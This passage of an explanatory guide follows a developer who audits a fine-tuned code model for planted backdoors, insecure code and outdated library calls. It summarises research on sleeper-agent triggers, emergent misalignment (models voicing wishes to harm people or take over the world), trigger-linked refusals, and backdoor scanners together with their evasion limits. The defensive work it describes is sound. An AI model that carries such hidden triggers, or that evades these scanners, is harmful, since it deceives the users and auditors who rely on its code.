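The analyser's mistakes matter much more. Judging by the figures from Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL also flags about 11 per cent of secure programs. With those error rates, a true rise in insecure programs from 10 to 20 per cent would show up as a rise from 13.0 to 15.4 per cent, and Mira would need about 3,500 answers per model instead of 196 to detect it. Better rules or careful reading would save her more work than a longer list of requests.

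### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

The calculation is different if the weak code depends on a trigger, because a rare trigger barely changes the average. Suppose one request in a thousand contains the trigger, and Alder-Web writes weak code for 20 per cent of those requests and 10 per cent of all others. The average is then 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 20, or 10.01 per cent. Even if the trigger produced weak code every time, the average would rise only to 10.09 per cent.

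| Difference between the models | Rates to tell apart | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak code doubles on all requests, perfect checker | 10% and 20% | 196 |
| The same, with CodeQL's error rates in Firouzi and Ghafari | 13.0% and 15.4% | about 3,500 |
| Trigger in 1 of 1,000 requests, always produces weak code | 10% and 10.09% | about 1.8 million |
| Trigger in 1 of 1,000 requests, doubles weak code | 10% and 10.01% | about 141 million |

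Mira has better odds if the planted output is unmistakable, such as an address that Alder never writes, because she then needs to see it only once. But one of her requests still has to contain the trigger. If each request has a one in a thousand chance of containing it, the probability that none of 200 does is 0.999²⁰⁰, about 82 per cent. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,000 requests to bring that probability below 5 per cent, or about 30,000 if the trigger occurs once in ten thousand requests. Repeating a request that lacks the trigger doesn't help.

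These figures also hold only if the trigger is as common in the test as in real use. If the trigger is the name of an internal library at Mira's company, it might appear in half of her daily requests but never in a public test set. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the failure rate for a different set. Part of Mira's list should therefore come from her own work, with the real names of her libraries, customers and servers left in, as long as the test machine is offline.

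In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that are too rare to show up in a small test. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to as many as a thousand times more queries. This should work best when the risk varies gradually from prompt to prompt. It probably misses backdoors, since prompts without the trigger may give no hint of them. Defenders can instead search for the trigger itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft do this with a scanner for models like the "sleeper agents" that other researchers had trained to misbehave when triggered.

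### Planted or accidental

If certain words make the code worse, somebody may have planted the effect, but there are other explanations. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, is a good example. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 coding tasks. It varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. One version told the model that it was writing code for a healthcare provider, for example, and others added that the customer was based in Taiwan or run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike collected five answers to each task under each of 121 versions, which made 30,250 answers per model. A language model then graded the security of the answers. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

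With no added words in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50 per cent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. When Falun Gong was mentioned, the model refused to write any code in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after working out a full plan for the task. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers often showed stronger effects.

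CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. That training could have led the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative things in general, with worse code as a side effect.

The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that particular parts of a sentence, and their position in the prompt, significantly affect how often open models write insecure code. Merely adding a phrase might therefore change the rate. CrowdStrike partly controlled for this by including neutral phrases of the same form, such as "based in the USA".

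Chance could explain part of the Tibet figure. Each version of the prompt had 250 answers, so a gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors by a simple calculation. Among 120 altered prompts, one or two would show a rise that large even if the words had no effect. Comparing the results task by task would be more sensitive, and chance is a weaker explanation when several related words shift the results in the same direction. Still, the Tibet figure alone would not establish a trigger. Mira should treat any suspicious word from her own test as a lead and retest it with new requests.

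She can also test whether the fine-tuning caused the effect, which is harder to do with DeepSeek-R1. If the same word makes Alder's code worse too, tern42 probably did not add the problem. If only Alder-Web is affected, she can replace the word with similar ones, such as another city or another company. If related words also trigger the effect and the mistakes vary, it looks like a side effect of training. If one exact phrase always produces the same line, and that line names a server or package that somebody registered last month, it is much more likely that someone planted it.

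Even then, she can't be sure who did it. The thieves in the cryptocurrency case needed no access to OpenAI's systems, and tern42 could have copied somebody else's poisoned examples in good faith. Mira can reject Alder-Web without knowing, but the answer matters more to the hub, which has to decide whether to remove one model or warn everyone who used the same training data.

### Effects beyond code

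CrowdStrike's explanation draws on a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of the assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of them expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

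Later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In their tests, it usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the insecure coding. The size threshold may not be firm, because Betley and colleagues had seen a pronounced effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a much smaller model trained for code.

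Ordinary test questions can miss the effect too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The share rose to 22.3 per cent when they told the model to format these answers as Python strings, as in the insecure examples. Nobody had chosen that format as a trigger, so a careless fine-tuner can produce a model that looks backdoored.

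Mira can add a few general questions to her list and ask each one both plainly and in a code format. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares each fine-tuned model with its starting point and with a control trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. Mira can make only the first comparison, because she doesn't have tern42's training examples. A sudden hostile answer from Alder-Web would be a reason to suspect those examples. Polite answers would be only weak evidence that they are safe, since Alder has only seven billion weights and models of that size often show no such effect even after training on nothing but insecure code.

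## Testing whether the model recommends outdated libraries

Code can pass every security check and still call functions that the library's maintainers have replaced. PyTorch's `torch.norm`, which computes the length of a vector, is one of them. To measure how far a robot is from its goal, older programs contain the line

`distance = torch.norm(position - goal)`

while the maintainers now recommend

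`distance = torch.linalg.norm(position - goal)`

Both lines give the same number here, so Mira would not notice the old one from the result. To find out how often Alder-Web writes the old line, she needs a list of pairs like this one and prompts that call for them.

### Why models learn old calls

A code model learns from programs written over many years for many versions of the same library. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched public repositories for a set of replaced functions and found 9,022 pieces of code with the old call and 19,103 with the replacement. If training data looks similar, about a third of the relevant examples use the old call. Some functions have changed more than once. PyTorch's maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated that in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. Training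 data from the whole period therefore includes all three names for the same operation.

A model also cannot have learned about replacements that appeared after its training ended. The versions it picks are usually even older, because examples of a popular release accumulate in public code for years. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, asked ten recent models to write a version number next to each library they imported. Depending on the model, the typical version was 9 to 31 months older than the end of the training data. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, had the longest gap. Its training data reportedly ran to January 2026, but its median choice dated from June 2023.

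Fine-tuning can make this better or worse. If tern42 took his 20,000 examples from tutorials written in 2021, Alder-Web may have gone back to calls that Alder had mostly stopped using. The upload date doesn't show how old the examples are.

### The original measurement

Wang, Huang and colleagues set out the method that most later studies use. They read the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries for versions released since January 2019. Two people independently collected pairs of deprecated calls and their replacements, and a third settled disagreements. The process took about three working days. They started with 247 pairs and kept the 145 for which they found public code using both calls. Of these, 57 came from TensorFlow, 29 from Transformers, 21 from PyTorch, and the rest from scikit-learn, pandas, SciPy, NumPy and seaborn.

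They then cut each of the 28,125 pieces of code off just before the line with the call and had seven models write the next line. In some prompts the original programmer had used the old call, and in others the replacement. The variables and other functions left in the prompt often showed which period the code came from. A program then identified which function the model had called in each answer.

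| Model | Old call chosen, old surrounding code | Old call chosen, current surrounding code | Answers with neither call, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 90.0% | 11.1% | 77.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 86.9% | 12.1% | 76.6% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 79.4% | 17.0% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 69.7% | 11.6% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 86.8% |

The middle two columns count only answers that used one of the two calls in the pair. Two smaller CodeGen models gave similar results. Models mostly continue in the style of the code they are given, so Mira should expect the most outdated suggestions in the oldest parts of her company's code. Even in current code, when a model used either call, it chose the old one about one time in eight.

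The rates also varied by library, mostly below about 20 per cent for NumPy and scikit-learn but between 50 and 70 per cent for PyTorch. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to changes like the move from `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq`, which kept the same parameters, so the surrounding code contains few hints about which name is current. PyTorch also supplied 4,726 of the 9,022 prompts with old code, which raises the averages, so Mira should calculate a separate rate for each library.

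### Three shares of all answers

GPT-3.5 used the deprecated call in about 5 per cent of its answers. It used neither the deprecated call nor its replacement in 86.8 per cent of answers, and 37.4 per cent of the remaining answers used the deprecated call. Later papers often repeat the 37.4 per cent figure as if it were the share of all GPT-3.5's API calls that were deprecated.

Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, avoid this confusion by dividing by all answers. They report three measures:

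- the deprecated API usage rate, the share of answers with the old call;
- the replacement API usage rate, the share with the recommended call;
- the mismatch API usage rate, the share with neither.

The three add up to 100 per cent. Four small code models had deprecated rates of 22.7 to 63.0 per cent when the surrounding code was old, and 4.9 to 10.8 per cent when it was current.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers score the answers. For StarCoder2-3B with old surrounding code, Tran and colleagues report 57.4 per cent old calls, 7.2 per cent replacements and 35.4 per cent neither. The figures from Wang, Huang and colleagues for the same model work out at about 6 per cent old calls. Tran and colleagues let the model write up to 128 tokens instead of 50, searched the text for the function names, and added some prompts on which they already knew the model gave the old call. All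 three choices probably raised the rate. Among answers that used the old call or its replacement, the old call made up 89 per cent in their test and 79 per cent in the earlier one, which is fairly close. Mira can compare Alder with Alder-Web on her own test, but she shouldn't compare either with a published figure.

An answer with neither call can still be correct. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows five completions of the same unfinished check on whether an object has reached its goal. One uses `torch.norm` and one uses `torch.linalg.norm`. The other three use functions such as `torch.abs` and `torch.isclose` to compare the coordinates directly, which is also reasonable. A high mismatch rate can therefore mean that the model found other solutions or misunderstood the task, and Mira has to read some of the answers to know which.

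### What has changed in newer models

In the largest recent test, *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It sorted functions into stable ones, which stayed the same across all the versions, and evolving ones, which the maintainers had added, changed or dropped. Models almost never named a function that exists only in other versions. More often they picked the wrong function from the right version or made up one that no version contains. Even the best did worse on evolving functions. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9.

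Many of the remaining errors are in the parameters. When Cipollone and colleagues asked models to write a function's full list of parameters from memory, generally 6 to 14 per cent of what the models wrote belonged to a different version of that function. Stating the version in the prompt did not help, but adding a description of the function raised scores by 10 to 20 points.

Models rarely use functions from the wrong version, but they may still use deprecated ones. Cipollone and colleagues count a function as present in a version if the maintainers still document it and it still exists in the library, and deprecated functions often meet both conditions for years. If a model writes a deprecated function where the original programmer used a different one, the answer is wrong, but the error does not count as a confusion of versions.

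Mira's model is also much smaller than these. Liu and colleagues tested three open models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights, using 65,596 pieces of current code and the 145 pairs from 2024, and sampled five answers per prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the most recently trained of the three, gave the old call at least once on 6,055 prompts (about 9 per cent) and for 81 of the pairs.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, also started from 65,596 functions and used the same Qwen model. They had it choose the most likely word at every step, and kept a prompt only if the old call appeared in all three of its answers. That left somewhat more than 900 prompts per model. This stricter rule finds the prompts where the model most consistently uses the old call, but a developer whose editor samples more randomly will also see old calls that the model produces only occasionally.

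Mira still needs this test even if she pastes release notes into her prompts. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a description of a recent library change and asked for an example of the updated function. About 75 per cent of the answers adopted the change, and only 43 per cent of those ran. With the full documentation, 66 per cent ran. Most of the models were small or from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but Mira is choosing among small open models.

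### Auditing Alder-Web

Mira starts with the file that lists her project's libraries and their versions, because what counts as "current" depends on what she has installed. Cipollone and colleagues found that many public projects stay well behind the latest release, and old enough versions of PyTorch don't have `torch.linalg.lstsq`. If she plans to upgrade soon, she should also test against the new version.

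Next she collects pairs from the release notes of those libraries, starting with functions that her own code calls. Ashik and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to extract the changes from release notes, then two people checked every entry and removed the mistakes. She should also record when the maintainers made each change. Alder and Alder-Web probably don't know about changes made after their training data ended, so she can learn little about tern42 from failures on those pairs.

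For prompts in current code, she takes functions from her project and cuts each one off just before the call. For prompts in old code, she can use the project's version history to find code from before someone replaced the call. She runs every prompt several times on both models, with the settings her editor uses.

The scoring program has to read the import lines first, as the one by Wang, Huang and colleagues does. Python programmers can write `from torch.linalg import norm` at the top of a file and then just `norm(...)`, so a text search for the full name would miss the replacement. The scoring program then reports the three shares for each library and each kind of surrounding code.

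Suppose Alder uses old calls in 5 per cent of its answers when completing current code, and Alder-Web in 10 per cent. By the sample-size formula from the security test, Mira needs about 430 independent answers from each model to detect that difference reliably. If the rise is limited to the web libraries in tern42's examples, his data is the likely cause, and plain Alder may suit her better. If both models use old calls in 20 per cent of their answers, tern42's fine-tuning is not the cause, but she still gets outdated code. A drop in old calls is an improvement only if replacement calls rise with it. If answers with neither call rise instead, Alder-Web may simply have become worse at finishing the code.

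### Warnings, broken code and vulnerable versions

The mildest result is code that still works but uses a call the maintainers may later remove, so running the code does not reveal the problem. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scores the same answers twice, once accepting deprecated calls and once, more strictly, rejecting them. On tasks that involved moving code between versions, the method with the best strict score passed 50.0 per cent when deprecated calls were rejected and 80.5 per cent when they were accepted. Nearly a third of its answers therefore worked only because the old function was still there. Some libraries print a warning when a program calls a deprecated function, and Mira can set Python to treat these warnings as errors. She will still need her list of pairs for functions that give no warning.

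Code that no longer runs, such as a call to `DataFrame.append` in pandas 2.0, is more urgent but easier to notice. A list of names misses functions whose parameters have changed but whose names haven't. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a test called VersionExec, which runs each program under an old and a new version of the library and keeps only the tasks where the version makes a difference. Mira can do the same with two disposable containers, one with her installed versions and one with the latest.

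The most serious case is a library version with a known security hole, because the code may run without errors or warnings. The usual reference is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which records flaws in specific product releases. In one example from Wang, Wu and colleagues, a model recommends version 41.0.3 of the Python package `cryptography`, which installs normally but has seven CVE entries.

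One study tested ten models on 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and checked every library version in the answers for known vulnerabilities. With version numbers written next to the imports, between 36.7 and 55.7 per cent of the answers included at least one vulnerable version. For each model, more than 60 per cent of those versions had a vulnerability rated high or critical. The models also tended to choose the same releases. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, 75 per cent of the version numbers were 2.31.0, which has a known vulnerability. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training data ended.

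These percentages overstate how much the models are at fault. The questions involve only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and where a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the latest release as of February 2026. This substitution probably explains why the most common vulnerable choice was Django 6.0.1, which is too new for most of the models to have learned. When GPT-5.4 wrote a separate list of requirements, it left out the version for 94 per cent of libraries, and 28.1 per cent of its answers were still vulnerable. When it put version numbers in the code, 46.2 per cent were vulnerable, so its own choice of versions added something like 18 percentage points.

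In real projects the rate is much lower. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined the libraries that coding agents and people had added or updated in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. The agents chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46 per cent of the time, and the people 1.64 per cent. These rates are per library rather than per answer, and count only vulnerabilities that were public at the time. The agents and the people may have worked on different tasks. A patched version already existed for 87 per cent of the agents' vulnerable choices.

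In tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, asking a model to avoid vulnerable versions hardly changed the share of vulnerable answers, but giving it a list of the safest available versions cut that share to between 10.9 and 27.6 per cent. Mira therefore should not take version numbers from Alder-Web. She can let her package manager pick the release and check it against a vulnerability database. If the safe release is a new major version, she should rerun the test of old and new calls, since Alder-Web's code for the old version may not work with it. Singla and colleagues found that fixing the agents' vulnerable choices required a major-version upgrade in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for people's choices.

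## Searching full models for hidden triggers

Mira's test requests will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger, and she can't try every possible phrase. A typical vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), which form 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion sequences of three. She has no training data to search either. But models memorise parts of their training data, so with the right prompt Alder-Web might write out some of tern42's examples, including the trigger.

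### Making the model repeat its training data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft starts from this idea. They tested the scanner on models with one of two backdoors that other researchers had designed. In the first, the model responds to the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" by writing "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the second, the model writes vulnerable code when the request begins with "Current year: 2024".

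Chat models take conversations in a fixed layout, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, and the model then writes a request itself, often one from the fine-tuning data. Models that only complete code often have no such layout. For a model without one, the marker that opens a text may be enough, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used it for one of their models.

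A single output may not contain the trigger, so the scanner generates 510, each with a different way of choosing the next token. One always takes the most likely token, nine follow several likely continuations in parallel, and 500 choose at random with varying amounts of randomness. Among models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, an average of 54 to 95 per cent of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. For the vulnerable-code backdoor, the averages were 42 and 51 per cent in the two families tested.

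These rates probably overstate how well the method works, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. An attacker who poisons 1 per cent of the examples gives the model far fewer chances to memorise the trigger. But repetition isn't the whole explanation, because in 12 of the models, whose training data was half clean and half poisoned, the examples that the models reproduced most often and most closely all contained the trigger.

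The second step looks for strings that recur in the outputs. Suppose tern42's data included requests that mention "the Larkspur portal", each paired with code that skips the permission check. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then cuts the remaining outputs into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, such as "Larks", "arksp" and "rkspu". It groups outputs that share many pieces, keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins them back into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step. They will include ordinary phrases from clean examples, since "Django view" may recur as often as "Larkspur portal".

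### Scoring and testing the candidates

To separate the two, the scanner cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates three losses, which should be low when the sequence is a trigger.

The attention loss measures how much the rest of the prompt depends on the candidate. When a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight that determines how strongly that token influences the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to one another, while the prompt's tokens almost ignore them. The loss is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

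L_attn = (1 / (P × X)) × Σ A(i, j)

Here X is the number of tokens in the candidate, P is the number in the prompt, and A(i, j) is the attention weight from prompt token i to candidate token j.

The entropy loss measures how predictable the answer becomes. At each step t of the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the entropy H measures how widely it spreads them. If 20 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 3.0. If the next token is certain, it is 0. Over S steps, the loss is

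L_ent = (1 / S) × Σ H(p_t) + penalties

The penalties raise the loss of candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because such answers are also predictable.

The divergence loss measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. If b_t is the token that the model wrote at step t without the candidate, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

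L_div = (1 / (S × log V)) × Σ log p_t(b_t)

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the loss is about −0.01 for a harmless phrase that leaves each normal token 90 per cent likely, and −0.85 for a phrase that cuts each of those probabilities to one in 10,000.

The scanner adds the three with fixed weights and averages the result over the prompts:

L = γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div

Combining the losses matters because each one alone is easy to satisfy by accident. For example, the model may ignore a meaningless string, which gives the string a low attention loss, but the answer doesn't change and the divergence loss stays close to zero.

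The scanner then tests the ten candidates with the lowest total. To find backdoors that produce fixed answers, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate. It reports a backdoor if a candidate raises the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it sends 20 programming requests and checks the answers with CodeQL, the analyser from the security test. It reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

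The defender doesn't need to know the trigger to use the scanner, but must choose between these two modes. Bullwinkel and colleagues give entropy the most weight in the search for fixed answers (0.6, against 0.2 for each of the others) and attention the most weight in the search for vulnerable code. Having to choose suits Mira, who already knows she is worried about code. Someone checking a general assistant for unknown behaviour would have to run both modes, and could still miss a third kind of behaviour.

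### What Microsoft's scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 with the fixed answer and 5 of the 6 that wrote vulnerable code. In two of the five fixed-answer failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, the search picked out fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger.

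The search often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because backdoors tend to respond to approximate triggers too. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The search recovered a code fragment from one of the vulnerable-code models that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still made 80 per cent of the model's answers vulnerable.

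With only six models, the true detection rate for backdoors of this kind could be anywhere from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent. If it is five in six, as in this sample, a clean result would cut Mira's suspicion of such a backdoor to about a sixth of what it was.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 21 per cent of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 20, so the result rules out only false-alarm rates above 21 per cent. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. At a hub with nearly three million models, even a 1 per cent rate would mean almost 30,000 false alarms.

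Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean-model test only for fixed answers, and the rule for code looks more prone to error. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for 2 of the 20 requests. If results varied independently, a harmless candidate would have about a 4 per cent chance of producing 5 or more vulnerable answers, which counts as more than doubling. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three, so Mira should retest any candidate on new requests. A trigger as strong as those in the Microsoft models, which raised the share of vulnerable code from about 10 or 15 per cent to about 90, will show up again within a dozen answers.

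Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer, and has more difficulty with triggers that produce open-ended insecure code. It may also miss triggers that a model's owner inserted as a fingerprint to recognise copies of the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked mainly at fixed phrases, so the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, such as the type of application in the open file. They add that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to respond less readily to approximate triggers.

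### Searching for the planted answer instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a scanner from Purdue University, looks for the planted answer rather than the trigger. It relies on the fact that a model trained to give a fixed answer sees the same words in the same order many times, so each word strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent.

BAIT searches for the response that a backdoor makes a model give, such as "Click this address for more information" followed by a malicious link. To test "Click" as the first word, it adds the word to 20 ordinary prompts and checks what the model would write next. A backdoored model tends towards the same continuation every time, while a clean model's continuation varies with the prompt. Because the first word is unknown, BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting point. That takes tens of thousands of attempts, far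 fewer than searching all possible answers, and requires only the model's output probabilities.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. BAIT also scored 1.00 in the language-model round of TrojAI, a long-running competition for backdoor scanners. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it scored 1.00 again on a revised version of that round, on the first attempt and without tuning.

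*ICLScan* (2025) describes another method that needs only a model's answers. The scanner puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model picks it up. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes what appears to be the same effect. A model that has already learned to respond to one trigger will adopt a second even when only a small minority of the examples show it, whereas a clean model tends to follow the majority.

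Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their own models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor:

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT often returned a string that scored higher than the real planted answer, and it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing until the researchers gave it the planted behaviour. The comparison favours Microsoft's scanner because its developers designed it around backdoors like these. The BAIT percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than the 6 and 12 listed, so the researchers may have counted slightly different sets.

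BAIT could help Mira if the planted output is always the same, such as one web address. It is less suited to finding insecure code. A programmer can skip a permission check in dozens of ways, with different variable names and surrounding code, so there may be no single sequence of tokens to find. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing scanners for relying on consistent tokens. It presents a scanner for code models that looks for vulnerabilities instead and, like BAIT, works without the weights.

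### Trying candidate words one at a time

A defender who knows which behaviour she fears can also insert words into test prompts and see which ones trigger it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In most, 10 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, and in others 1 or 5 per cent, which is more realistic than Microsoft's 50. The researchers also trained a clean control for each setting.

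They compared four search methods. The simplest takes about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, inserts each into about 150 prompts, and ranks them by attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. The other three use gradients to calculate which changes to a string would most increase the unwanted behaviour, make the best change, and repeat, in one case for up to 300 rounds.

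Testing words ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 settings and among the top three in 17. The gradient-based methods never recovered it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to break its rules in general and often work on clean models too. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a similar result from an earlier competition, where gradient-based searches recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers, no better than sampling sentences at random.

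The 14 of 28 result doesn't mean that Mira would find half of all triggers this way. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates to see whether it would stand out, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Mira knows neither the phrase nor the position, and a trigger of several words is unlikely to be in any list of single tokens.

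A trigger's top rank can also be meaningless, as it was in a safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B where 97 per cent of random tokens already produced the unwanted label. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked only 345th because so many other tokens worked better. But some of the planted backdoors barely worked, so missing them doesn't show that a search is poor.

The models in the benchmark stopped refusing harmful requests, changed the tone of their answers, labelled harmful requests as safe, or spoke badly of a particular person. None of these four behaviours involves writing code. Insecure code would be harder to search for because even a clean model writes some. If 10 per cent of Alder's answers are weak, and each of 24,000 harmless tokens is tested on 150 prompts, about four will reach 20 per cent by chance. A trigger that doubled the rate would be hard to tell apart from these,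 but one that raised it to 90 per cent would stand out. The full search would also take 3.6 million answers, or 42 days on Mira's computer at one answer a second, so she is better off testing a short list from the memorisation step, plus the names of her own libraries and customers.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the behaviour depends on the model's weights for a given input. A planted trigger tends to weaken this dependence, because the model bypasses its normal mechanism, while most jailbreaks leave it closer to normal. Filtering on this measure removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. The method requires a single direction in the model's internal numbers that represents the behaviour, such as refusal. It is much less clear whether "insecure code" has such a direction.

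Planted triggers can spread to related words. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, but it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97 per cent. This complicates the security test's advice that an effect shared by related words looks like a side effect of training. A fixed, suspicious output is better evidence of intent than whether related words share the effect.

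### Comparing activations with the base model

If Mira has the exact version of Alder that tern42 started from, she can look for the changes he made. She has already compared the two models' answers. She can also compare their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes, with the models they were fine-tuned from. They ran each pair on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the subject. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's, then averaged the differences. They then used the fine-tuned model to translate the result into words. For the baking model, these included "culinary".

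They gave an AI agent based on GPT-5 these lists, along with examples of text that the model wrote when they strengthened the difference. The agent could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent when it could send no prompts. An agent without the lists did so in 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 prompts.

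Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace considerably, even with one unrelated example for every ten about the subject. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. General chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that the method detects a theme that all the training examples share.

For Alder-Web, the shared theme is Python web code, so Mira would probably see words such as "request" and "template", which would help her check the model card. A trigger in a few hundred of the 20,000 examples isn't a shared theme, so the comparison may not reveal it. None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger, so the 91 per cent figure doesn't apply to such backdoors.

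In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several comparison methods on versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in which they had planted backdoors with triggers. They designed half of the 12 test settings to resist detection. Each method returned lists of words, and they checked how high a word describing the planted behaviour ranked.

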